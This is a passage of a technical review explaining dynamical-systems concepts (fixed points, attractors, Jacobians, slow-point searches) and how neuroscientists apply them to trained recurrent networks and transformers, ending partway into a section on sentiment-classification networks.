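# Dynamical systems methods from neuroscience for understanding artificial neural networks

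## What a dynamical system is, and how neuroscience came to use the idea

A dynamical system is anything, such as a swinging pendulum or the weather, whose state changes over time according to a rule. Dynamical systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies these rules, especially where they take a system in the long run. Neuroscientists have used the theory for decades. They treat the joint activity of many neurons as a single point moving through a space and try to explain a computation, such as holding a choice in mind until it is time to act, by the shape of the point's path. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also consist of many simple units whose activity changes step by step, and researchers have applied the same methods to them.

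Artificial networks are much easier to study than living brains because an engineer can inspect every unit and connection strength. A neuroscientist records only a sample of a brain's neurons and has to infer the rule governing their activity from those recordings. How much the borrowed methods explain about an artificial network depends on the network and on what we treat as "time" in it.

### One unit, worked through

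The state of a network is the list of all its activations (the numbers its units hold) at one step. With two units, the state is a point on a plane; with a thousand, a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The update rule is the function that turns one state into the next. Applying it repeatedly produces a sequence of states called a trajectory.

The smallest useful example has a single unit with activation h and the update rule h → tanh(2h). The unit feeds its activation back to itself with a connection strength of 2, and the S-shaped function tanh squeezes the result into the range between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the trajectory runs 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and then levels off at about 0.958. Starting from −0.1, it takes the same values with a minus sign, and starting from 0, it stays at 0.

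A fixed point is a state that the update rule maps to itself. This unit has three, at 0, 0.958 and −0.958. If a state is a tiny distance d from a fixed point, its distance one step later is about d times the slope of the rule at that point. The slope of tanh(2h) is 2(1 − tanh²(2h)), which equals 2 at h = 0. A displacement of 0.001 from 0 therefore grows to 0.002 and then 0.004, so the state moves away and 0 is an unstable fixed point. At ±0.958 the slope is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to roughly a sixth of its size at each step, and both fixed points are stable.

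The starting states that lead to a given stable fixed point form its basin of attraction. Here every positive number lies in the basin of 0.958 and every negative number in the basin of −0.958, with the unstable fixed point 0 as the border. The unit can therefore store one bit of information that small disturbances do not erase.

With many units the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries measure how much a tiny change in each unit now changes each unit one step later. For a network with the rule h → tanh(Wh), where W is the matrix of connection strengths, the entry in row i and column j is W_ij multiplied by (1 − h_i²), where h_i is the unit's value after the step. A Jacobian has certain directions along which it only stretches or shrinks a change, and the factor for each direction is an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which make nearby states rotate around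 the fixed point as they approach or leave it. The fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1, and unstable if even one has magnitude greater than 1. A fixed point that pulls states in along some directions and pushes them away along others is a saddle point.

Eigenvalues also determine how long a disturbance lasts. The time constant is the number of steps in which the disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. For an eigenvalue of size λ below 1, it equals −1/ln λ, which is about half a step at 0.17 and about 50 steps at 0.98. Neuroscientists usually write the rule in continuous time, as *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) does: dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the input and f gives the rate of change rather than the next state. The boundary between stable and unstable is then at an eigenvalue with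 real part 0 rather than size 1, a difference that readers moving between the two literatures can easily miss.

### Where trajectories end up

An attractor is a set of states to which all nearby states converge as the update repeats. The two stable fixed points of the single unit are point attractors, the simplest kind.

An attractor can also be a continuous line of fixed points. Suppose two units both move to the average of their activations, so that (a, b) → ((a+b)/2, (a+b)/2). Every state with equal activations is then a fixed point, and every other state lands on that line in one step. The eigenvalue is 1 along the line and 0 across it. An input that adds 0.1 to both units shifts the state along the line, where it stays, so the pair keeps a running total of its inputs. This is a line attractor, and it can hold a graded value, whereas the single unit could hold only a plus or a minus.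 It requires precise connection strengths. If each connection has strength 0.49 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue along the line drops to 0.98 and the stored total decays with a time constant of about 50 steps. The only remaining fixed point is the origin. The other states on the old line become slow points, which the update rule changes only slightly; for example, (0.5, 0.5) moves to (0.49, 0.49). Vyas and colleagues make the same point about linear systems in general, which integrate their input well only when finely tuned.

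If the line of fixed points closes into a loop, it forms a ring attractor, which suits a quantity that wraps around, such as an angle. Neuroscientists have used ring attractors to model the rodent's sense of head direction.

On some attractors, the state keeps changing. If we reverse the sign in the single unit, to h → tanh(−2h), the state eventually keeps alternating between 0.958 and −0.958. A sequence of states that repeats exactly after a fixed number of steps is a periodic orbit, and an isolated periodic orbit is a limit cycle. The limit cycle here is stable because nearby states approach it. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but its orbits are not isolated. Each starting height has a separate orbit, so a light tap moves the pendulum to a neighbouring orbit and nothing brings it back.

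On a chaotic attractor, the state stays within bounds but never repeats, and trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate per step at which nearby trajectories separate (if positive) or converge (if negative). For the unit at 0.958, it is the logarithm of 0.17, about −1.8. A single tanh unit cannot be chaotic, because its rule either always rises or always falls, but the humped rule h → 3.9h(1 − h) can. Its exponent is roughly 0.5, so a difference of one millionth between two starting values grows to the size of the attractor within about thirty steps.

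### Inputs, and rules that change

The systems so far were autonomous, meaning that they ran without input, but most networks receive inputs. With an input u, the single unit's update becomes h → tanh(2h + u). If the unit is resting at −0.958, one pulse of u = 1 raises it to −0.72, which is still in the lower basin, so it falls back. One pulse of u = 2.5 raises it to 0.53, in the upper basin, and it then climbs to 0.958 without further input. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this system as its basic illustration of a neural computation. Its example is a one-bit memory whose output must match the sign of the most recent input pulse, and a large enough pulse carries the state over a saddle point to the other attractor.

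A steady input can remove a fixed point. The lower one disappears when u is held above about 0.53, so at a steady 0.6, which is less than the pulse that failed, the state drifts upwards from wherever it started. Vyas and colleagues call slow or constant inputs contextual because they change which computation the system performs instead of supplying data for it. Anyone reporting the fixed points of a driven network therefore has to specify the input.

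When the rule itself changes from step to step, "fixed point" loses its ordinary meaning, because a state that one rule leaves unchanged will generally move under the next. Eigenvalues can also mislead. Suppose one rule turns (a, b) into (0, 2a) and another turns it into (2b, 0). Each has only eigenvalues of 0, and each on its own reduces any state to zero within two steps. But alternating them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), then to (0, 8). Each rule is stable by itself, so an analyst who examined them separately would miss this growth.

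### From single cells to populations

The physicist John Hopfield gave the idea of computing with attractors its best-known form in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), which described a network that recalls a whole memory from a sufficiently large part of it. At random times, each neuron adds up the signals from the others, weighted by connection strength, and turns on if the sum exceeds a threshold or off if it doesn't. Storing a set of patterns means raising the connection strength between two neurons by 1 for each pattern in which they agree and lowering it by 1 for each in which they differ. This rule makes the connections symmetric, and for symmetric connections Hopfield defined a quantity, the energy, that no update can increase. The network therefore changes until it reaches a state where its energy can fall no further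 through any single update, and if there are not too many stored patterns, that state is usually one of them.

Hopfield measured the basins of these memories in simulations. With 30 neurons and 5 stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when its starting state differed from that pattern in up to 5 neurons, but only 20% of the time when it differed in 12. With 100 neurons, 5 stored patterns were almost always stable, but when 15 were stored, only about half survived with few errors. Hopfield put the storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron.

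He also tried 30 neurons with random, asymmetric connections and no stored patterns. For a typical set of connections, 50 runs from random starts all finished in one of two or three end states. Occasionally the network fell into a short cycle or wandered chaotically near one state. So a network can have a handful of attractors even when no patterns have been stored in it. Later work therefore needs null models, which are comparisons, such as shuffled data or an untrained network, that show what would appear without the structure a researcher claims to have found. The model has since been applied to much more than memory, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews its use for cell differentiation and the self-assembly of molecules.

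Experimenters came to the dynamical view differently, by studying the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface that helps to control movement. From the 1960s, they recorded single neurons in awake monkeys and tried to work out what each cell's firing rate represented. They found many correlations but, as Vyas and colleagues recount, little agreement. Some held that the activity represents the velocity of the hand, others that it drives the muscles more directly. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) add in *Embodied sensorimotor control* that individual cells respond to mixtures of movement parameters and of time, which makes it hard to assign a specific role to any one cell.

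In the population view, researchers study how the present state of all the cells, together with their inputs, produces the next state, rather than what each cell stands for. Some cells may matter only because they affect the activity of others, and need not represent anything outside the brain. To obtain a state, an experimenter counts the spikes of every recorded neuron within a short window, such as 10 milliseconds, and treats the counts as coordinates.

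Movement preparation is one case where the dynamical view changes how neural activity is interpreted. In a common task, a monkey sees a target but has to wait for a signal before reaching for it. Neurons in the motor cortex are active during the wait. On the older account, this is a weak version of the movement activity, held below a threshold. On the dynamical account, it sets the initial condition, the starting state from which the movement activity unfolds. Vyas and colleagues judge that the evidence favours the dynamical account. They think the arm stays still during the wait because preparatory activity lies mostly along directions in state space that cancel out on the way to the muscles. Once movement begins, the state tends to rotate. It remains unclear how far the cortex generates that motion by itself, as a pendulum does once released, because they also cite an experiment in which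 skilled movement required continuous input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

Recordings of undisturbed activity show only the paths the brain happens to take, so testing whether a state is an attractor requires pushing the activity off its path. Inagaki and colleagues did this in 2019 in mice that had to remember, during a delay, which direction to lick. Vyas and colleagues report that activity in a frontal region, the anterior lateral motor cortex, moved towards stable points that corresponded to the two directions. After a disturbance with light, which switches genetically modified neurons on or off, the activity usually returned. Sometimes it moved to the other point instead, and then the mouse licked the wrong way. The one-bit unit responds to small and large pulses in the same way, and this behaviour is much stronger evidence for attractors than converging trajectories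 alone. The region is not necessarily autonomous, since Almani and colleagues depict the same result as a pair of attractors guided by an external, slowly rising signal.

Most recordings show neither the inputs nor the rule. Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics, and that a model whose inputs are unconstrained may need no internal dynamics at all. Neuroscientists can get around this problem by training an artificial network on the same task as the animal and studying the network, whose rule is known. They were analyzing artificial networks this way well before anyone proposed a "neuroscience of AI".

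### What can count as time in an artificial network

The networks they trained were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one position at a time and carry a state forward. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural network designs, gives the update as h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)), where h(t) is the state and x(t) is the input at position t. An RNN is therefore a driven dynamical system.

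Most large language models use another design, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and the second is a small network that works on each position separately. Each part adds a correction to the vector, so that after layer ℓ the vector is x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + F_ℓ(x(ℓ)), where F_ℓ is the layer's total contribution. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token. Because attention mixes positions, the complete state is the set of residual streams at all positions, not the stream at a single position.

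Four things can serve as time in such networks, and for some of them the rule changes from step to step.

Position in the sequence is the natural choice of time variable for a recurrent network, which applies the same F at every position while the input changes. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, but its attention uses a record of all earlier positions. This record grows with each token, so the transformer has no fixed-size state for F to update.

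In a transformer, layers are the obvious candidate for time steps, since each one changes the residual stream a little. But each layer ordinarily has its own weights, so the rule changes from step to step and the warning about alternating rules applies in full. Al Mubasher and Awad would not count depth as time. They class ordinary layered networks as static because nothing persists from one evaluation to the next, although they allow that a transformer producing text can be read as recurrent. One can still follow a trajectory through the layers, but "fixed point" and "attractor" must be redefined before anyone can look for them there.

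A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it produces its output, so the update rule stays the same at each repetition. If the input text also stays the same, the repetitions are close to a textbook autonomous system, and we can ask whether the state settles, cycles or does neither. A related family of models skips the repetitions and defines the internal state as a fixed point, the solution z of z = F(z, x), where x is the input.

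The last candidate is the round of generated text. Someone asks a language model to paraphrase a passage, then gives it the paraphrase with the same instruction, and so on. The model and instruction stay the same, so the rule is the same in every round, but the state is now a piece of text. Text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, so the rule has no Jacobian in the ordinary sense. Most models also pick their tokens partly at random. The rule then determines only the probabilities of the next state, and a passage that came back unchanged in one round may change in the next.

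## Finding fixed points and linearising around them

The update rule of a trained recurrent network is known, but with hundreds of units nobody can solve it for fixed points by hand. Running the network until it settles finds only stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds only those that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddle points, which often lie on the border between two basins of attraction and so affect how the network switches from one stored value to another. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed a search that finds all three kinds, and it became the standard way to analyse trained recurrent networks.

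### The search

The search relies on a single number, q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖², where F is the update rule and the double bars stand for length. This is half the squared distance that the network moves in one step from state h. It equals zero at a fixed point and is positive everywhere else, so an optimiser can look for fixed points by making q as small as possible. (Sussillo and Barak work in continuous time, where F is already the velocity, and therefore write q = ½|F(x)|².) The procedure has six steps:

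1. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it visits, and pick some of them at random as starting states.
2. Choose an input and hold it constant.
3. From each starting state, reduce q by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts h a little in the direction in which q falls fastest. Leave the connection strengths alone.
4. Keep the end states whose q is below a chosen threshold.
5. Merge end states that are so close together that they must be the same point.
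6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and read its eigenvalues.

The descent in step 3 can reach unstable points because it does not follow the network's own motion. For example, the single unit h → tanh(2h) has fixed points at 0 and ±0.958. Starting from 0.1, the unit climbs to 0.958, but gradient descent on q with a step size of 0.5 moves through 0.055, 0.028 and 0.014 towards the unstable point at 0. The descent reaches 0 from any start between 0 and about 0.44, and 0.958 from any start above that.

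Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a network of 1,000 units that had learned a three-bit memory, in which each of three outputs has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used the saddles, they increased the size of one input pulse in small steps. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle until the pulse was large enough to carry it into the next memory. The saddles arose through training, and some pairs of memories had more than one between them.

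Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum where q is above zero. At a steady input of u = 0.54, the unit h → tanh(2h + u) has just lost its lower fixed point, and its steps shrink to 0.0036 near h = −0.711. There is no fixed point there, but a state coming from below takes roughly forty steps to get past. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost of a fixed point. *A ghost mechanism* (2025), a study of sudden improvements during training, applies the search to networks at successive stages of learning and reports that two new fixed points emerged during the jump in performance.

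### What the linear picture gives

Close to a fixed point, a network behaves almost like a linear system. If Δh is the displacement from the fixed point and x is the deviation of the input from its constant value, then Δh(t+1) ≈ J Δh(t) + B x(t), where J is the Jacobian and B is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. In a linear system the effects of separate inputs add up, so an analyst can study each one separately.

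The time constant is τ = 1/|ln|λ||, a form that also covers negative and complex eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives about 100 steps and 0.999 about 1,000. Small numerical errors matter a great deal this close to 1, since going from 0.998 to 0.999 doubles the time constant. An eigenvalue of 1.001 also gives about 1,000 steps, but there the disturbance grows instead of decaying. Time constants are useful because one can compare them with the length of the task, as Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues did in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) for networks that judge whether a review is favourable.

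Each eigenvalue has a right eigenvector, which is the direction in which activity persists, and a left eigenvector, which determines which inputs get stored there. Suppose that two units near a fixed point follow the rule (a, b) → (a + b, b/2). One eigenvalue is 1, and its right eigenvector is (1, 0), because activity in the first unit alone stays as it is. A pulse of 0.1 to the second unit takes the state from (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.05), then to (0.15, 0.025), and the state approaches (0.2, 0). The same pulse to the first unit would leave only 0.1. The left eigenvector is (1, 2), so an input (a, b) leaves a stored amount of a + 2b. An input of (0.2, −0.1) leaves nothing, since it halves at every step. Input to the second unit therefore has twice the effect on the memory that input to the first has, which the right eigenvector alone would not show, because the second unit's entry in it is zero.

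In general, the effect of an input x after k steps is the sum over all eigenvalues of λᵏ r (ℓ · Bx), where r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors for λ, scaled so that ℓ · r = 1. If J is symmetric, the two vectors point the same way. In trained networks they usually differ, and when the right eigenvectors are far from perpendicular (a non-normal Jacobian), a disturbance can grow for a while even though every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude.

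A complex pair of eigenvalues gives the speed of rotation around a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, with a steady input selecting the frequency. For each frequency, the network's state moved in a loop, and they found a fixed point in the middle with two unstable directions, corresponding to a complex pair of eigenvalues. The rotation speed computed from this pair closely matched the target frequency, which was unexpected because the state stayed far from the fixed point. They looked for the reason and found that the linear term in the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 trajectories.

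A linearisation that predicts one step well can still predict a whole sequence poorly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared one of their networks with its linearisation at the nearest fixed point and found an error of about 10% after a single step. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the original, so the loss of accuracy came from the approximation and not from an inability of linear systems to do the task.

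### When an eigenvalue has size 1

The Hartman–Grobman theorem formally justifies linearising around hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. In some neighbourhood of such a point, the trajectories of the full system match those of its linearisation after a continuous distortion of the space, so corresponding trajectories approach or leave the point in both systems. The theorem does not specify the size of this neighbourhood.

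Three update rules for a single unit show why the exception is necessary. At h = 0, the rules h → tanh(h), h → h and h → h + h³ all have slope 1, so they have the same linearisation, in which every state stays where it is. But the first rule slowly moves states towards 0, the second keeps them where they are, and the third moves them away from 0. The difference comes from the cubic term, which linearisation drops.

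Unfortunately the exception includes line attractors, which neuroscientists care about a great deal, because a line attractor has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge the problem but think it has caused little trouble in practice. In a trained network the eigenvalue is more likely to be 0.999 than exactly 1, so the theorem applies, though perhaps only in a neighbourhood too small to be useful.

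### The threshold problem

A loose threshold in step 4 can make a single fixed point look like a line attractor. The rule h → tanh(h) demonstrates this. The following calculation is original to this report.

The only fixed point of this rule is 0. For small h, tanh(h) is about h − h³/3, so one step moves the state by about h³/3, and the squared step is about h⁶/9. Maheswaranathan and colleagues define q as the squared step divided by the number of units, here one, and accept points with q below 10⁻⁸. Every state with |h| below about 0.067 passes that test. A search from many starting states could therefore return a line of "fixed points" from −0.067 to 0.067, with eigenvalues between 0.995 and 1, although the state drifts towards 0 from every point on the line except 0 itself.

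Tightening the threshold does not help much, because q depends on the sixth power of h. The threshold has to fall by a factor of a million to make the false line ten times shorter. Running plain gradient descent for longer does not help much either. At h = 0.067, the slope of q is so small that descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the state by only about 10⁻⁷ per iteration.

Whether the false line matters depends on how long the task lasts. A state at 0.067 takes about 1,000 steps to fall to half its value. Over 175 steps, roughly the average length in words of the Yelp reviews in the sentiment study, it loses about a fifth of its value. A network with this rule could therefore keep a usable running total for one review without a line attractor. Over 10,000 steps, the state falls to 0.012, losing most of the stored value.

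The example does not by itself undermine the sentiment study, which found similar results with other thresholds and showed that the networks' states almost stopped changing within a few steps when there was no input. We should also expect training to produce approximate fixed points. As *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out, an exact fixed point holds a state forever, but a network in training only has to hold it for a finite time.

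Published thresholds vary enormously. For their slow points, Sussillo and Barak tried cut-offs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring dynamics from recordings, uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. The default in CANNS, a software package, is 10⁻¹². These numbers are comparable only if the definition of q is the same. In a network of 1,000 units, a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ on the squared step per unit permits a total step about 22 times as long as the same cut-off on Sussillo and Barak's q. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) sets no fixed threshold. It ranks about 1,000 candidates by speed and keeps the slowest 100 for its eigenvalue analysis, regardless of how fast those 100 are. The terminology can also confuse, because *Interpretation of the Intent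 Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), a study of networks that sort users' requests, calls every point with q below 10⁻⁸ a "fixed point".

Anyone reporting slow points should call them that rather than fixed points, define q, give the threshold, and show how the results change when the threshold varies by several orders of magnitude. The distance the state would drift during the task, as a fraction of the length of the supposed line attractor, is more informative than q. It also helps to run the network from the slow points for much longer than the task requires.

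Sussillo and Barak did this with a 100-unit network that outputs the average of its last two input pulses and so must store two values. The search returned a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. When they ran the network from points on the sheet for 1,000 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 30 seconds in a normal trial, it drifted along paths organised by just two fixed points. They add that even these two might have been slow points rather than true fixed points, but with q around 10⁻²¹ the difference would not matter in practice.

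### What the search can miss

The list of fixed points may be incomplete however many starting states one uses, and papers differ in how many they use. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000 visited states, and *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) describes 500 starts with 1,000 descent steps each. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starts for each rhythm its network produces, namely the average state and five copies of it with random disturbances of size 0.01. Six starts so close together may well find the fixed point that the rhythm surrounds, but they can't support a claim about how many fixed points the network has. Starting from visited states is sensible because a fixed point far from all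 the states the network visits probably plays no role in the task, but the search may then miss a saddle that the network passes only rarely.

The results also depend on the input held constant in step 2. The fixed points of the sine-wave network exist only while its steady input is on, so a search with zero input would have missed them. For the three-bit memory, zero was the natural choice, because the inputs are brief pulses and the question is what the network does between them. Zero is a less natural choice for a network reading text, which receives a word at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average of all word vectors as the input and obtained similar results, but that average was very close to zero, so this was a weak test. In the navigation study, the simulated agent never stands still, so the researchers fed the network the average of its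 four possible movements and let the network settle. After about 25 steps of settling, the agent's position became harder to read from the network's state, which they took as a sign that the state was heading for fixed points irrelevant to the task.

Noise can move fixed points too. If noise enters a unit before its S-shaped function, the function's curvature makes the average next state differ from the next state without noise. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) therefore runs the search twice, once with the usual q and once with a version that accounts for the noise.

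A more basic limitation is that a network may operate far from any fixed point. The only fixed point of the alternating unit h → tanh(−2h) is 0. The search will find it, but the unit leaves 0 and never returns, and finding the cycle itself requires a different search. In large chaotic networks, the separation between fixed points and activity can be systematic. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) calculates where the fixed points of a standard model lie and finds that they and the network's activity occupy separate shells of the state space. A distant fixed point can still explain the motion, as it did in the sine-wave network, but Sussillo and Barak could tell only by comparing its predictions with the actual trajectories.

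### Learning the linear pieces together with the network

Even with a complete list of fixed points, researchers must choose which one to linearise around at a given moment. They usually choose the nearest, though there is no firm justification for this. Smith and colleagues avoid the choice by training a second system, which they call a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, alongside the recurrent network.

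The second system has its own state, a. At each step, a small auxiliary network takes the previous state a(t−1) and outputs an expansion point e, around which the system then moves linearly: a(t) = e + J(e)(a(t−1) − e) + B(e)(x(t) − x*), where x(t) is the input and x* is the constant input chosen for the analysis. The matrices J(e) and B(e) are the derivatives of the recurrent network's own update rule, so the two systems share their connection strengths. Training minimises a weighted sum of four quantities:

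- the recurrent network's error on the task
- the switching system's error on the task
- the squared distance that each expansion point moves under the recurrent network's rule, which pushes the expansion points towards fixed or slow points
- the squared distance between the states of the two systems

After training, each system can run without the other. The auxiliary network supplies an expansion point for any state, so no separate search for fixed points is necessary. On the three-bit memory task and on a task in which a context signal determines which of two noisy inputs to add up, the switching system had a smaller error over whole trajectories than the standard linearisation had when predicting one step at a time.

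A drawback is that training the two together can change the network under study. On the three-bit task, the combined training produced eight fixed points with some eigenvalues very close to 1, an arrangement unlike that of an ordinarily trained network. When Smith and colleagues started the combined training from the weights of an ordinarily trained network, its fixed points changed to the new arrangement too. They saw no dramatic change on the context task, nor in a model fitted to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. For the monkey data, the switching system ended up using the same linear dynamics at every moment of every trial. Four of its five main planes of rotation resembled those that an established method for detecting rotations found in the recurrent network's states.

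The method is therefore better suited to building a network that can be analysed than to explaining an already trained one. It could still test the whole approach. Smith and colleagues expect the approximation to fail only where switching between linear pieces describes the dynamics poorly, so a network where it failed would be interesting.

### Exact solutions and moving fixed points

For one class of networks, a search is no longer necessary. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin et al., 2024) considers networks whose units have piecewise-linear activation functions, made of straight segments with kinks between them. Within any region of state space that contains no kink, the network is exactly linear, so solving a set of linear equations gives its fixed point, if there is one. The obstacle is the number of regions, which can reach 2ᴺ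 for N units with one kink each.

Pals and colleagues also require the matrix of connection strengths to have low rank R, which confines the dynamics to an R-dimensional subspace. Each kink then cuts that subspace along a flat boundary, and when R is 2, N such cuts produce at most 1 + N + N(N−1)/2 regions. For 100 units, this means solving at most 5,051 pairs of equations instead of working through about 10³⁰ regions. The method finds every fixed point, stable or not, without a threshold, but it doesn't extend to networks with smooth functions such as tanh or with high-rank connections. For networks in general, *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* describes another approach to solving the fixed-point equations globally.

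Sussillo and Barak left open what to do while the input is changing. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) addresses a related problem in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier (Darlow et al., 2025). The classifier runs for 50 internal steps on one picture and keeps a running record of which units were active together. This record influences the next step, so the rule for updating the units' activity keeps changing. Hannagan froze the record and the other stored quantities at a given step, then applied the frozen rule repeatedly until the state stopped changing. He did this for 256 images at 12 steps each, and the state settled in 3,055 of the 3,072 cases. At every fixed point, all eigenvalues had magnitudes below 1, and the median magnitude of the largest was 0.15.

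Because the record changes, the fixed point moves at every step, and the network's state lags behind it. On average, the state was 5.9 units from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Hannagan also restarted the frozen rule 3,456 times, from random states and from states belonging to other images, and every run ended at the same fixed point as before. This is good evidence against a second attractor at the steps tested, but it doesn't rule out unstable fixed points, because repeatedly applying the rule cannot find them.

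Hannagan's comparisons with untrained networks show that the attraction comes from the design rather than from training. An untrained network also had a stable fixed point everywhere, with a median largest eigenvalue of 0.05, and so did one that combined the trained image-processing stage with an untrained recurrent part, with a median of 0.24. The lag also follows largely from the contraction. The frozen rule shrinks the distance to its fixed point to about a ninth in a single step, so the state gets close to the old fixed point just as the record changes and the fixed point moves. The contraction does not explain how far the fixed point moves at each step, or why about three quarters of its squared motion is the same for every image.

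## Attractors found in trained recurrent networks

Hopfield's simulations showed that even networks with random connections have a few attractors, so finding fixed points in a trained network does not by itself explain how it does its task. The explanation needs to be tested, for example by changing the input gradually or damaging selected units. The studies below cover tasks of increasing difficulty, from storing three bits to switching among fifteen tasks, and some tested their attractors much more rigorously than others.

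### Eight memories

The simplest case is Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network, which has one stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations it had to store. These fixed points arose from training that specified only the network's outputs, whereas the designer of a Hopfield network places the memories by hand.

The simplest design that would work for this task is three separate copies of the one-bit unit h → tanh(2h). Each copy has two stable fixed points and an unstable one, so together they have 27 fixed points. Eight are stable, twelve have one unstable direction, six have two and one has three. The trained network also had eight stable points, but it had 18 unstable ones instead of 19, and 16 of those had a single unstable direction. Solving the task therefore requires the eight stable points but not a particular set of saddles between them.

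Sussillo and Barak's test with gradually stronger pulses is good evidence that a saddle controls the switch from one memory to another, but they ran it for only one of the 24 possible single-bit changes.

### Choosing which evidence to add up

A network making a decision often receives information it should ignore. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied this problem in two monkeys and then in an artificial network. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets, so the same dots could require opposite answers.

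The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in flexible behaviour. They pooled 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each mixed several neurons, most from separate sessions. As evidence accumulated, the population state moved gradually along one direction, the choice axis. Motion and colour also temporarily moved the state along their own axes.

Strong but irrelevant motion pushed the state further along the motion axis than moderate, relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. This counts against a common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant input before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. The axes also kept nearly the same directions in both contexts, which counts against the idea that the cortex selects an input by turning it towards the choice axis. Both monkeys showed this result for motion, but one monkey's data for colour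 were ambiguous.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, with two noisy inputs and a context signal that did not change the strength of those inputs. They explained the network's solution with an approximate line attractor, which holds the accumulated evidence, and a selection vector, which determines how much of an input ends up on the line. The selection vector is the left eigenvector associated with the slow direction.

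A small linear system shows how this works. Let the state be (c, m, k), where c is the choice, m is motion and k is colour. In the motion context, the rule is (c, m, k) → (c + m, m/2, k/2). A motion pulse of 0.1 eventually adds 0.2 to c, as in the earlier example with two units. A colour pulse of the same size displaces the state just as far at first, but dies away without affecting c. In the colour context, the rule is (c + k, m/2, k/2), so a colour pulse changes c and a motion pulse does not. The choice axis and the two input axes are the same in both contexts, but the selection vector changes from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 2). In a network of nonlinear units, a context signal can cause such a change by moving the state to a region where the units respond with different slopes.

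The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, and the irrelevant input had no effect on its choices. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that monkeys use it. As *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains, a brief input moves the state along the line by the dot product s · i, where s is the selection vector and i is the direction of the input. A context signal can change this product by changing s, i or both. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, one in which context changes the recurrent dynamics and one in which it subtly changes the inputs. The two performed equally well. The artificial network does not have this ambiguity,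 because the experimenters set its inputs.

Researchers still use the method. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* applies it to networks with low-rank connectivity and linearises each network around one slow point per context. One point per context is enough only if the selection vector is about the same along the whole line.

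### Keeping score of a review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for a line attractor in recurrent networks trained to read a review one word at a time and then judge whether it was favourable. They used a plain recurrent network and three with gates, which are multiplicative controls on how much of the old state to keep. The gated networks were the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN. They trained each kind separately on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and analysed the best network for each combination of network type and dataset.

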